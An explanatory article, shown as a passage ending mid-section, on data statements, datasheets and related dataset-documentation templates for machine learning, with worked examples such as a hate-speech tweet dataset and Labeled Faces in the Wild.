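# Data statements and datasheets for datasets: what they record, where they are required, and what they change

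## Why did researchers ask for datasets to be documented?

Data statements and datasheets are structured written accounts of a dataset, the collection of examples that developers use to build and test a machine-learning system. They record why the dataset exists, who and what is in it, how its makers collected and labelled it, and which uses it does not suit. Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed the data statement in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. It was designed for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the datasheet, for machine-learning data of any kind, in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They circulated a first draft in March 2018 and published the final article in December 2021. Dataset documentation is the general term for both forms and the similar ones that followed.

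The two groups worked in parallel and had much the same complaint. Developers were training systems on data they knew little about, and researchers were publishing results without saying whose language or faces the data contained.

### Datasets and the people behind them

A dataset for NLP is a body of speech or writing, often with labels. Each review in a collection of film reviews might be labelled "positive" or "negative", and a developer can use the collection to build a system that predicts the labels of new reviews. Sometimes the data already includes something that can serve as a label, such as the reviewer's star rating. Otherwise, people have to add the labels.

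Bender and Friedman use "speaker" to mean anyone who produced language in the dataset, including people who typed it. An annotator adds labels or transcriptions. Annotators may be trained researchers or crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and annotators often correct a first pass by software. The curator decides what goes in by picking documents, choosing whom to interview or writing search terms. Curators are discussed less than annotators, but their choices can greatly affect what the dataset contains. For example, a curator who gathers abusive tweets by searching for a list of slurs will find little abuse that doesn't contain those slurs.

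People who train or test systems on a dataset may never have met its creators. By the time they have a question, the creators may be out of reach or may have forgotten the answer.

Developers use data to train and test systems. During training, software adjusts a model until its outputs fit the examples, and the model picks up whatever patterns the examples contain, including unwanted ones. For testing, developers hold back other examples and count how often the finished system gets them right, so the test data limit what anyone can claim about the system.

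Language identification, the task of working out which language a text is in, shows how easily a claim can go beyond the evidence for it. In 2005 P. McNamee published an article whose title called the task "a solved problem suitable for undergraduate instruction". The evidence was accuracy close to 100% on a test covering ten European languages, which was too few to support such a general claim. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*, put that result at the start of their conference slides and then asked, "Whose language are we identifying?"

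### What researchers left out

By 2018, NLP researchers who released a new dataset usually described the labelling carefully and briefly noted the language and type of text. Those who reused someone else's data wrote less. Bender and Friedman found detailed descriptions of speakers or annotators "very rare", and annotators were typically identified only as "experts" or "crowdworkers". They based this on their knowledge of the field and gave no count. They also cited surveys of two conferences, in which 33 to 81% of papers omitted something more basic, the name of the language they studied.

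The range is so wide because the two figures were counted in quite different ways. *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP* (Bender, 2011) examined the 98 papers of a 2009 European conference. Of these, 45 dealt only with English, and in 33 of the 45 the researchers never directly said so. That is a third of all the papers and nearly three quarters of the English-only ones. Readers had to guess the language from the example sentences or from the name of a well-known English resource. The 81% comes from Robert Munro (2015), who asked crowdworkers to read about 300 abstracts from that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference, and to list any languages they saw. Some of those researchers presumably named their language later in the paper, so the higher figure measures what a reader learns from skimming.

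A later check puts the ACL figure near the bottom of the range. In *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* (2022), Ducel, Fort and colleagues read a sample of 420 ACL papers from 1979 to 2020 and counted a single mention of the language anywhere in the text as enough. Researchers had named the language in 55% of the papers and had no need to in another 13%, which were mostly theoretical. In the remaining 32%, they should have named it but didn't. At LREC, a conference on language resources, this was true of only 8%. The team then ran software over nearly 14,000 papers from the two conferences and saw no clear change over the decades, apart from a rise at ACL in 2020. Where they could work out the unnamed language, it was always English. Leaving out the name also hinders research about the field. The search software used for *Shoulders of Giants* (2024), a survey of how openly NLP researchers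 share their work, could not find papers with no language name in the abstract.

Bender argued that leaving the language unnamed misleads readers, because the method then looks as if it works for language in general. Researchers often wrote that their methods "apply" to other languages, which may mean only that the program will run on them. Her example was software for splitting words into their meaningful parts. Its designers wanted it to work for any language and tested it on four, which was unusual. On the F-score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, it reached 79.4 for English and about 66 for both Turkish and Finnish. If the designers had tested it only on English and not named the language, readers would have had no hint of this gap.

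### Three kinds of bias

Bad generalisation is a scientific fault, and it becomes an ethical one when a system fails the same people each time. Bender and Friedman took their definition of bias from a 1996 paper by Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in which a computer system is biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. This excludes random errors and systematic differences that wrong nobody. Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases by where they come from.

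Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters a system through its data. Robyn Speer reported in 2017 that a system for judging the tone of reviews scored Mexican restaurants below others with similar star ratings. It used word representations built from general web text, where the word "Mexican" often appeared near negative words. Technical bias arises from constraints and design decisions that look neutral, such as the order in which a program processes its data. For example, a program that fills places alphabetically until they run out will unintentionally disadvantage applicants with surnames like Young.

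Emergent bias appears when people use a system for a population or setting it was not designed for. Several studies before 2018 found that speech recognisers, and programs that tag words as nouns or verbs, worked better for people who resembled those in the training data. In a January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues raised the same worry about image software, citing a test of three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong up to a third of the time on darker-skinned women.

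Of these, documentation helps most with emergent bias, because nobody can spot a mismatch between two populations without knowing who the first population was. It also helps diagnose pre-existing bias. Knowing that the word representations came from general web text was key to explaining the restaurant scores. Bender and Friedman claimed much less benefit for technical bias, which is reasonable because a description of the speakers will not reveal a bad sorting rule.

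### A disease alert that failed in Abuja

Bender and Friedman invented a case to show how a data statement might help. A university hospital in the Upper Midwest of the United States builds DiseaseAlert, which scans local Twitter posts for signs of infectious disease and warns physicians what to test for. It works, and patients do better. The university releases the software for free, and City Hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, installs it with the university's help. Together they adapt it by having it scan tweets from Abuja.

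Over time, the system leads Abuja's physicians to order unnecessary tests, and it misses local health trends. The same code works well at home, and only after a long search do the developers trace the fault to a third-party language identifier. DiseaseAlert first runs each tweet through this identifier, which discards anything it does not classify as English. The identifier's makers had trained it only on highly edited text from the US and the UK. It classified much of Abuja's everyday English as "not English", so most of the relevant tweets never reached the part of the system that looks for disease.

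This is emergent bias. When the hospital's IT staff adapted the system to Abuja, they changed the source of the tweets but kept the identifier without examining it. If the documentation had included a data statement for every component, they could have noticed the problem then, before any physician relied on the system. They could have read that the identifier's training data was edited US and UK English, looked at the incoming tweets, and asked for a different identifier or a retrained one. A statement about only the university's own data would not have been enough, because the problem came from the data behind the identifier, which neither hospital had built.

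The case is invented, but its technical half is sound. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) found that existing language identifiers performed worse on tweets in African-American English than on text associated with white speakers. *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English* (Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor, 2017) likewise reported much worse results on dialect in social media than on standard text. The scenario grew out of work by Jurgens and colleagues, whose identifier substantially increased the amount of usable text from underrepresented populations in a case study of health tracking on Twitter.

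The part of this scenario that depends on people is conjecture. The identifier's makers have to write the statement, the university has to pass it on, and somebody in Abuja has to read it and realise that "edited US and UK text" means the identifier may work poorly on local tweets. Running the identifier on a few hundred of those tweets would have exposed the same fault more reliably, but the statement gives people a reason to run that check. Bender and Friedman described their scenarios as plausible rather than predictive, and held that nobody could demonstrate the effects of data statements before people had used them.

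### Borrowed models

The word "datasheet" comes from electronics. Every component on sale, however simple, has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, which engineers consult before putting the component into a circuit. Gebru and colleagues wanted the same for datasets. Their 2020 draft compared datasets to capacitors, which store charge. All real capacitors differ a little from the ideal, and a difference that is harmless in one circuit can be serious in another. Biases in a dataset can spread through a whole system, just as the effects of a faulty capacitor spread through a circuit.

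The analogy has a weakness, which is visible in the same draft. International standards cover how to manufacture and test a component, but dataset creators in 2018 had no comparable set of agreed tests. Engineers reading a component's datasheet get measurements, whereas dataset users would mostly get the creators' own prose description.

Medicine and psychology offered a closer model than electronics for data about people, since speakers and annotators resemble study participants. Bender and Friedman pointed to reporting rules in both fields that call for standard information about a study's participants. That information lets a physician judge whether a trial's results apply to a particular patient. The 2020 draft of the datasheets paper added that drug trials with too narrow a range of participants had led to drugs that were more dangerous and less effective for some age, sex or racial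 groups.

### Two aims, and what the authors did not promise

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for two main reasons. They wanted dataset users to have the information they need to choose suitable data and avoid misusing it by accident. They also wanted dataset creators to reflect carefully on how they make, distribute and maintain a dataset, on the assumptions behind it and on the harm it might do. The second reason explains two of their recommendations. They advised creators to read the questions about content and collection before gathering any data, while they can still change course. They also advised against automating the answers, because a form that software fills in might inform users but would not prompt creators to reflect.

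Bender and Friedman focused more on readers, whether developers deploying a system or researchers interpreting a result. They too expected that writing a statement while creating a new dataset might influence what went into the dataset.

A datasheet can help a dataset's creator or its users without helping both. Writing one may lead a creator to rethink the whole project, even if nobody ever reads it. A datasheet written by an outsider years later may still help users, although by then it is too late to change the data. Gebru and colleagues wrote their worked examples this way, for datasets other people had made, and answered some of the questions by saying that they did not know.

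Neither group claimed that documentation would eliminate bias. Bender and Friedman called data statements an enabling infrastructure and compared them to accessible computer systems in the workplace. Disabled people need those systems in order to work, but they also need an employer to hire them. Gebru and colleagues said a datasheet could not be a complete solution because creators cannot foresee every use of their data and because finding unwanted bias often requires demographic labels on individuals. Creators may lack those labels, sometimes because of privacy protections.

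Completing a datasheet also doesn't verify the information in it. The 2020 draft describes datasheets as "not intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition". The final article omits this sentence but adds no checking procedure, so users still have to take the creators' word. If the creators are wrong about who their speakers were, they can answer every question and still pass the mistake on.

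## What does a data statement record?

Bender and Friedman divided the data statement into nine fields, which creators fill in mostly with prose. Creators are supposed to say when they don't know something, so that readers don't mistake a gap in knowledge for an oversight. The set of fields, or schema, is now in its third version, but the later versions keep nearly everything in the first, from 2018.

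### The nine fields of 2018

In the curation rationale, the dataset's creators explain which texts they included and why, as well as any later decision to cut the collection down. Users need this to judge what other kinds of text a system trained on the data might handle, especially when the dataset is too large to read through.

Creators identify the language variety with a tag and a description. The tag follows BCP-47, an internet standard for short codes that identify languages. For example, "en-US" means English as used in the United States, and "yue-Hant-HK" means Cantonese (yue), written in traditional Chinese characters (Hant), as used in Hong Kong (HK). The description adds what the code leaves out, such as that the writers are also fluent in Mandarin, or that the English comes from Palo Alto. Languages differ in structure, so a technique that suits one may not suit another. Bender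 and Friedman cited a 2010 study by Munro and Manning, who classified text messages in English and Chichewa. Information about the parts of words didn't help with English, but it helped greatly with Chichewa, which has complex words and very variable spelling.

The speaker demographic covers age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. It also includes the number of speakers and whether any have disordered speech, such as the slurring caused by dysarthria. Sociolinguists have found that pronunciation, word choice and grammar vary with speakers' characteristics, and people carry features of their first language into a second. This helps explain why speech recognisers do worse with people unlike those in their training data. Dataset creators often can't find out these facts or can't safely publish them, and Bender and Friedman allowed ranges in place of exact values.

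The annotator demographic records much the same facts about the people who labeled the data and those who wrote their instructions, plus any training in linguistics or another relevant subject. Annotators' experience of language affects how they read a text. Two people may disagree about whether a remark is a joke or an insult, and the model will learn whichever answer the annotator chose.

Creators describe the speech situation by recording when and where people produced the language, whether they spoke, signed or wrote it, and whether it was spontaneous or scripted. They also record whether people were interacting live and whom they were addressing, because people talk differently to friends and strangers, to children and adults, and to other people and machines. Text characteristics are the genre and topic, which affect vocabulary and sentence structure. A system trained on news reports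 will have had few examples of the abbreviations people use in text messages.

A data statement describes recording quality only for audio and video. One of Bender and Friedman's two worked examples is a set of 49 video interviews with staff of the international criminal tribunal for Rwanda. The interviewers used high-definition equipment, but the offices weren't soundproof and the recordings have some background noise, which anyone training a speech recogniser on them would want to know.

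The last two fields are "other" and the provenance appendix. "Other" is for anything relevant that doesn't fit elsewhere, such as the demographics of the curators. The appendix is for datasets built from existing ones, and it contains the data statements of those sources. Without it, users of the new dataset would know what its creators did but not whose language is in the source datasets.

### The long form and the short form

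A statement with all nine fields can take up a page or more, which is too long to repeat in every article that uses the data, so Bender and Friedman proposed a long form and a short form. The long form belongs in the paper that introduces a dataset and in the documentation of systems built on it. For older datasets, someone can write a long form later and publish it on a project website or in an archive.

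The short form is a summary of 60 to 100 words with a pointer to the long form. It was meant for any publication that uses the dataset to train, tune or test a system, and for some system documentation. Bender and Friedman acknowledged that repeating the summary for very well-known datasets might seem redundant, but they wanted researchers to consider each time whether the data suited the work. They asked researchers to report any mismatch, though they did not require a perfect fit.

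### About 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech

Their other worked example was a dataset of labels for about 19,000 tweets, which Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Bender and Friedman wrote its data statement two years later from conversations with Waseem, who approved it and now publishes as Zeerak Talat.

The curators wanted to study automatic hate speech detection, and whether software learned better from labels by experts or by crowdworkers. They gathered tweets by searching for contentious terms. They collected the first terms through feminist Facebook groups, then added others from the tweets they found and from their own intuition. The final list has 17 entries, including a racial slur, an insult for feminists, phrases linking Arabs and Islam with terrorism, and the initials of an Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*. They also collected the timelines of some people who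 used the terms often.

The tweets came from more than 1,500 accounts, and the curators never contacted the account holders. Using general information about Twitter's users and their own impressions of the tweets, they guessed that the writers included adults both under and over 30, that most were white, and that most were native English speakers. They had no direct information about gender or socioeconomic status. They knew that the tweets included mainstream Australian and US English but not which other varieties were present.

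Much more is known about some of the annotators. The curators knew only the country of residence of the 1,065 crowdworkers, who lived mainly in Europe and the Americas, but they described the 16 experts in detail. They had recruited the experts for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which considers how sexism combines with racism and other forms of discrimination. Thirteen were women and three were men, all between 20 and 40. Eleven described themselves as white European, two as East Asian, two as Middle Eastern or Turkish, and one as South Asian. Twelve were native speakers of Danish, three had grown up with Danish and another language, and one was a native speaker of Swedish. By income, five were upper lower class, seven middle class and two upper middle class. Bender and Friedman didn't explain why the income figures cover only 14 of the 16 experts.

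The tweets date from April 2013 to December 2015 and are informal, spontaneous and at most 140 characters long. About 23% were reactions to *My Kitchen Rules*, probably written for other people watching at the same time. The racist tweets were mostly about Islam. The sexist ones were mostly about the show, or came from people who denied being sexist. The remaining three fields (recording quality, other and the provenance appendix) contain only "N/A".

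### What a user can work out from it

A company that wanted to train a filter for abusive posts on its own discussion forum could foresee several problems from the statement alone. The curators searched for terms likely to turn up abuse, so the proportion of hateful tweets in the dataset does not show how common hate speech was on Twitter. A filter trained on these tweets may miss racism unrelated to Islam. It may also learn to treat the name of a cooking show as a sign of sexism, since so many of the sexist tweets were about that show. It could also make errors on longer posts or on slang from after 2015.

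The description of the experts is useful in the same way. Only one of the 16 was a native English speaker, and that person had also grown up with Danish. The experts might have misread some slang, or taken offence at a word that members of a group use among themselves. They also held similar political views, which the curators had selected for. That was sensible for a study of how annotators' knowledge affects a classifier, but the company would have to decide whether it wanted a filter that applied their standards.

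Readers still can't tell from the statement whether the dataset contains much African-American English, or whether the annotators judged it fairly, so the company would have to test the filter on such text itself. The statement also omits the number of tweets from each account. The average is about a dozen, but the curators collected whole timelines from some frequent users of the search terms, so a few people may have written much of the abuse. A filter could then learn those people's writing habits and fail on other people's tweets.

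The biggest gap concerns the labels. The statement doesn't include a definition of hate speech, the number of hateful tweets, or how often the annotators agreed. None of the nine fields Bender and Friedman filled in explicitly requires this information, so its absence wasn't an oversight on their part. A user would have to look for it in the original papers.

The short form, at about 70 words, leaves out more. It covers the number of tweets, the use of Australian and North American English, the deliberate selection for hate speech and the two groups of annotators. It omits the cooking show and the focus on Islam, which are probably the two facts most likely to change a developer's plans.

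### Trying the schema out on 29 datasets

Bender and Friedman called the schema a starting point and expected it to change with use. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe in *Data Statements* how they revised it. In May 2020 they held a three-day online workshop with 38 practitioners from 16 countries, most of whom brought a dataset to document. Just over half of the 29 datasets were in varieties of English, and the rest were in languages such as Basque, Javanese and Yoruba. The material ranged from tweets and biomedical text to proverbs.

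In small groups, one participant wrote the statement while another interviewed them about the dataset, field by field. Participants then reviewed one another's drafts and discussed what had been difficult. Two of the organisers later searched the worksheets and discussions for places where the schema had misled participants or had no room for what they needed to record.

Because the curation rationale was originally the first field, people filled it with general introductions to their dataset. The organisers moved it to third place, after a header and an executive summary where that material could go. People had also used the recording quality field for problems unrelated to sound recording, such as errors in text scanned from paper, unreliable access to an online platform's data, and broken links. The organisers renamed the field "capture quality" and widened it to cover these. People with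 translation datasets had needed to describe two or more languages, so the revised instructions ask for a description of both sides of a translation.

Participants also asked for five new fields: preprocessing, limitations, metadata, disclosure and ethical review, and a glossary. As a final check, the organisers looked for a field in their schema to match each question in Gebru and colleagues' datasheet. This led to only five more changes, all to field descriptions. They had set aside some datasheet questions as out of scope because they either didn't concern language data or would already be answered in other documents, such as those for an ethics review.

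The result was Version 2, which Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021) published in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. The table shows how its 15 fields relate to the original nine and to the 17 in the current version.

| Version 1 (2018) | Version 2 (2021) | Version 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| – | Header | Header |
| Short form (separate from the nine fields) | Executive summary | Executive summary |
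| Curation rationale | Curation rationale | Curation rationale |
| Provenance appendix | Documentation for source datasets | Documentation for source datasets |
| Language variety | Language varieties | Language varieties |
| Speaker demographic | Speaker demographic | Language user demographic |
| Annotator demographic | Annotator demographic | Annotator demographic |
| Speech situation; text characteristics | Speech situation and text characteristics | Linguistic situation and text characteristics |
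| – | Preprocessing and data formatting | Preprocessing and data formatting |
| Recording quality | Capture quality | Capture quality |
| – | Limitations | Limitations |
| – | Metadata | Metadata |
| – | Disclosure and ethical review | Disclosure and ethical review |
| – | – | Distribution |
| – | – | Maintenance |
| Other | Other | Other |
| – | Glossary | Glossary |

### What Version 2 changed

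Several of the new fields would have improved the hate-speech statement. The metadata field links to the annotators' instructions, a description of how the annotation was done and paid for, and measures of how far the annotators agreed. The preprocessing field lists every change made to the raw data apart from the labels. A system trained on text with standardised spelling, for example, may struggle with ordinary typing errors. The disclosure field covers funding, consent, ethics review and conflicts of interest.

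The header lists the dataset's authors and version number separately from those of the statement, which someone else may have written. The executive summary replaced the short form. It is still 60 to 100 words long, but it must now include at least one sentence on the curation rationale, the languages, and the size of the dataset, a requirement it could meet without mentioning the cooking show.

In 2018, creators were supposed to append the full data statements of any source datasets. Now they only have to link to the statements of the immediate sources. If dataset C came from B and B came from A, the statement for C refers only to B, and a reader who wants to know about A has to follow the links back. Bender and colleagues foresaw broken links and advised creators to include enough detail for the statement to make sense without them.

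Most of the guide is advice, with 16 general recommendations and 47 for particular fields. Recommendations worded as plain commands are essential, those with "should" are strongly advised, and those with "we recommend" describe one good way among others. The guide recommends the workshop's interview method to all creators, because an outsider's questions show how much detail a reader will need. It also advises creators not to give up on a statement just because some information is missing.

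These revisions are based on people's attempts to fill in the form, which are good evidence of where writers get stuck but weaker evidence of what readers need. Nearly all the participants had academic training in language technology and had chosen to attend a workshop on data statements. McMillan-Major and colleagues acknowledged that they had mainly worked with dataset creators. They left open how other groups read the statements and whether the statements reduce bias.

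### Version 3, the current schema

Version 3 began with a doctoral dissertation, *Language Dataset Documentation Design*, for which McMillan-Major (2023) analysed ethical guidelines and licences that set out what deaf and Indigenous communities expect of researchers. McMillan-Major combined the results with Version 2 and parts of the datasheet to make *Collaborative Discussions for the Documentation and Design of Linguistic Archival Resources* (C3DAR), a toolkit for communities and researchers creating a dataset together. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) then refined this work into Version 3 in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*.

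The main change in version 3, reflected in the word "creating" in its title, is that planning a dataset is now one of the guide's two stated purposes. Version 2 was chiefly a guide to describing a dataset, though it suggested that creators might also use the fields as a checklist for designing one. McMillan-Major and Bender reworded questions so that creators can answer them before they have any data. For example, "Why was this dataset created?" became "What is the intended purpose of this dataset?" They advise creators to start drafting before collection begins and to revise the draft whenever the design changes.

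The two new fields, distribution and maintenance, cover what happens after release. Creators state who may use the dataset and on what terms, whom to contact, where to report errors, and how long they will keep the data. Version 2 already included the licence and the list of known errors under metadata. The guide now also recommends a process for handling requests from people who want their data removed.

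"Speaker" became "language user", and "speech situation" became "linguistic situation". "Speaker" had always covered people who write, and Version 2 had explicitly included people who sign, but the word still suggested speech. The guide also added advice on anonymizing videos of people signing. Blurring faces, a common method, can remove some of the language because facial expressions are part of signed languages. The guide suggests restricting access to the videos as one alternative.

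Other additions in Version 3 give communities more say. Version 2 called for "locally appropriate" demographic categories, and in Version 3 the community decides what those are. Creators should ask community partners how they want to be credited, and agree on licensing terms with them if the data has significant cultural value. The guide's examples include the Kaitiakitanga License from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. For projects that a community leads or helps to design, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend C3DAR, which has the same content plus further advice on working together.

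Version 3 has been tested less in practice than Version 2. McMillan-Major worked from documents and spoke to several experts about the toolkit, but left a study with the communities for future work.

The publication dates can make it unclear which version is the latest. The journal article about Version 2 came out in March 2024, nearly three years after the workshop's results were ready and in the same year as the guide to Version 3. New statements should follow the Version 3 guide. Older statements are still usable, and the 2021 guide includes instructions for converting a Version 1 statement to Version 2.

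All three versions are for language data. McMillan-Major and colleagues considered how much of Version 2 would carry over to other kinds of data, such as video for detecting motion, sensor readings for self-driving cars and electrical signals from the brain. They judged that 11 of the 15 fields would need little or no change and that the other four would need replacing: language varieties, speaker demographics, annotator demographics and speech situation. The inclusion of annotator demographics is surprising, since people label pictures as well as text, and their backgrounds can affect those labels too.

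## What does a datasheet ask, and how do other templates differ?

Unlike data statements, datasheets are for any kind of data, including photographs, sensor readings and tables. Their questions cover everything from why a dataset was made to how it will be maintained. The final version, from 2021, has 50 questions in seven groups, plus a space for other comments at the end of each group. Gebru and colleagues told creators to skip any questions that don't apply. Nine of the questions are only for datasets that relate to people, which include any text that people wrote as well as medical records and photographs of faces.

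### The seven groups of questions

The questions on motivation cover the dataset's purpose, who created it and on whose behalf, and who funded it. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to spell out their reasons and be open about funders' interests. They don't specify when to answer these questions, but creators should know the purpose before they start.

Composition is the largest group, with 15 questions. Creators say what each example represents, such as a photo, a person or a country, and whether the examples are a sample from a larger set. If so, they explain whether the sample is representative and how they checked. They also state whether the dataset depends on outside material, such as tweets, that could change or disappear. For data about people, they consider whether anyone could identify an individual, including by combining the dataset with other data.

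The 11 questions on the collection process cover who gathered the data and how much they were paid, whether there was an ethics review, and whether the people in the data knew about the collection, consented to it, and could later withdraw their consent. Creators answer the composition and collection questions after gathering the data, but Gebru and colleagues advised reading them beforehand. This matters most for consent, because it is much harder to add a way for people to withdraw once their data has been collected.

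Creators should likewise read the questions on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling before that work starts and answer them afterwards. They record what they did to the raw data, whether they kept a copy, and whether their software is available. A worked example in the January 2020 draft by Gebru and colleagues describes film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee labelled by star rating. For ratings out of five, they counted four stars or more as positive and two or fewer as negative, and discarded everything in between. The training and test data therefore contain no lukewarm reviews, so a high test score doesn't show that a system could handle one.

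None of the datasheet's 50 questions explicitly covers annotators' instructions or how often annotators agreed. For language data, Gebru and colleagues suggested adding Bender and Friedman's questions, which would at least cover the annotators' backgrounds.

In the uses section, creators list what people have done with the dataset and what else it might suit. They also name any tasks it should not be used for, and anything about its contents or collection that could lead to unfair treatment of a group. There is no set time for answering these questions.

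The last two groups of questions, distribution and maintenance, are for creators to answer before they release the dataset, even within their own organisation. Distribution covers licences, other parties' rights in the material, and export controls. Under maintenance, creators name the dataset's host and explain how users can report errors, how long personal data may be kept, and what will happen to old versions. Gebru and colleagues included the maintenance questions partly to make creators plan for maintenance at all.

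### How product teams and lawyers changed the form

Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about two years. They began by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets, which exposed gaps and repetition in the questions. Then they gave the questions to product teams at two large US technology companies, in some cases helping the teams answer them, and noted where the questions didn't work.

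After this, they reworded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. Most of the final questions still begin with words like "is", "was" or "did", but are followed by a request for a description. This only partly works, because a team that hasn't looked for errors in its data can still just answer "no".

An early version of the datasheet had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, which the product teams tended to avoid. Gebru and colleagues moved its questions to the relevant stages, so questions about consent, for example, are now in the collection section. They found that teams were more likely to answer these kinds of questions there. They also added the section on uses.

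In another change, prompted by lawyers, Gebru and colleagues replaced explicit questions about regulatory compliance with questions of fact. Creators no longer have to judge whether they complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They state whether they told people about the data collection and whether individuals are identifiable, and someone with legal training can then judge compliance. An engineer can answer the factual questions more reliably, but a reader without legal training may not recognise a breach from the answers.

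These are useful observations from people who watched the form in use, but they published no figures on how many teams took part or how much the answers improved.

Later changes were smaller. The final article omits a question from the 2020 draft about the resources used to collect the data, including energy, and the carbon footprint of doing so. It also omits the draft's warning that a datasheet could expose an organisation to legal risk, for example by revealing proprietary information. That risk is an obvious reason for a company to keep its answers vague.

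### A datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild

One of the two test datasets was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs released in 2007 by researchers mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Developers use it to test how well software can determine whether two photographs show the same person. Its datasheet, by Gebru and colleagues, fills six pages of the 2020 draft. The final article includes only the datasheet for the film reviews.

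The answers about sampling are the most useful. The dataset contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, drawn from an earlier collection that Tamara Berg had built by running software over online news articles. The creators ran a face detector on those pictures, removed its mistakes by hand, took each person's name from the caption, and left out anyone they couldn't name. The dataset therefore includes only people who had been in the news and whose faces the detector found. The detector found few faces from the side, above or below, so a program that scores well on these photographs may not work on footage from a security camera near the ceiling.

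The creators published no demographic breakdown in 2007, so Gebru and colleagues took one from a 2014 study in which crowdworkers judged each person's age, gender and race from the image. The crowdworkers judged 77.5% of the people to be male, 83.5% to be White, 8.5% to be Black, and fewer than 2% to be aged 20 or under. With these proportions, a program can score well overall and still fail often on a small group. If the test cases matched them, a program that was wrong about a quarter of the Black people and right about everyone else would still score about 98%.

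The answer on consent is "No", with the explanation that the pictures and captions were already public. Gebru and colleagues answered "Unknown" to whether the people had been notified, but two questions later they wrote that nobody had explicitly told these people their images were going into a dataset.

They also didn't know whether anyone had done an ethics review or analyzed the dataset's impact on the people in it. In answer to the question about who collected the data and how those people were paid, they could name only the crowdworkers who had added the demographic labels years later, and didn't report their pay. They had chosen both test datasets largely because the original documentation was exemplary, so outsiders would probably find even less about most other datasets.

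Some of the answers are weak because of poor reasoning rather than missing information. The answer to a question about sensitive data, such as race or biometric data, is that nothing is confidential because it all came from news stories. Another answer describes the risk of harm as "minimal" because the data was already public. But a collection of named faces makes it easier to build a system that recognises those people, wherever the pictures came from. Gebru and colleagues also advised against using the dataset for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with minimal risk.

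One table also gives the wrong number of people (5,649), and a footnote links to the film-review dataset as the "original paper" on the faces, presumably a leftover from the other example. If the form's designers can make such mistakes, busier users will too.

### Labels that start from the data

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) describes a shorter alternative, designed at about the same time and modelled on the labels on food packaging. The 2018 version has seven modules. The first is compulsory and covers basic facts such as the file format, the licence and the percentage of missing values. The other six are optional and can include contact details, descriptions of each column, summary statistics, and plots of how two columns relate. One compares the dataset with an outside source such as a census, which might reveal that a harmless-looking column is closely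 correlated with race or income.

Software can produce several of these modules directly from the data, so they don't depend on what a creator remembers or chooses to disclose. But the prototype worked only on tables of fewer than 10,000 rows, and software can't determine from a table why someone made it or whether the people in it consented. Holland and colleagues mentioned consent only as a possible later module.

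In *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022) redesigned the label around warnings about specific uses. Users had told them that no single label could suit everyone, because people choose data with a particular task in mind. A user now selects a planned use and a type of prediction and sees the relevant known problems, with colours showing whether each has a known remedy. A separate page gives more general information, with many questions taken from the datasheet. The designers used the same template for all the first labels, which covered US COVID-19 figures, housing complaints and evictions in New York, and images of melanoma.

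This makes the label quicker to use than 50 written answers, but someone has to anticipate each use and write its warnings. Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledged that they might miss some. They had also replaced the computed statistics with written information, but hoped to bring the statistics back later.

### Google's Data Cards

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022), from Google, keeps the written answers but arranges them in layers. The researchers worked with 12 teams over two years to produce 22 cards, and used the recurring questions to make a template with 31 themes. Some themes go beyond the datasheet, such as the instructions given to labellers, definitions of technical terms, and the specialist knowledge users need. None is specifically about consent or workers' pay, although the researchers used consent to demonstrate a method for generating extra questions.

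Each theme has at least three levels of question. For sensitive information about people, creators first tick which kinds the dataset contains, such as race or religion. They then say whether they collected each kind deliberately or whether someone could infer it from the other data. Finally, they explain why the dataset contains this information and how it might affect the dataset's use. The first level is the easiest to answer but the least useful. The last is the hardest because creators have to put into words what they had taken for granted, but readers used these answers to judge risks.

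The cards are layered because their readers have different levels of expertise. Participants in the studies complained that existing documents were too dense and technical to be clear. A card should work for the least expert of its intended readers and let others find more detail.

A card can take a long time to write even if it is quick to read. One team spent about 20 hours on a card for a set of biographies. Teams saved time by copying a finished card for a similar dataset, but this produced identical, inaccurate answers and spread any errors in the original. Some teams deleted questions that later turned out to matter, or wrote "N/A" when they were unsure.

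The similarly named dataset card is the README file that describes a dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models. Pushkarna and colleagues listed it among similar forms that other organisations adopted after Google released its first card. According to *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), dataset creators across public repositories document uses best, and collection and processing worst.

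Creators can also adapt a general form to a particular field. Data Cards have optional blocks for different types of data, so a team with speech recordings could add a block about microphones and background noise. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding security information to the datasheet, whose maintenance questions cover general support but not security specifically. Each addition makes a form more useful in its field but makes datasets from different fields harder to compare.

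### Five documents instead of one

In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021) called for more documentation, written earlier. Software engineers write down what a program must do before they build it, then test it against that list. Hutchinson and colleagues proposed treating datasets the same way, with five documents, each with a designated owner.

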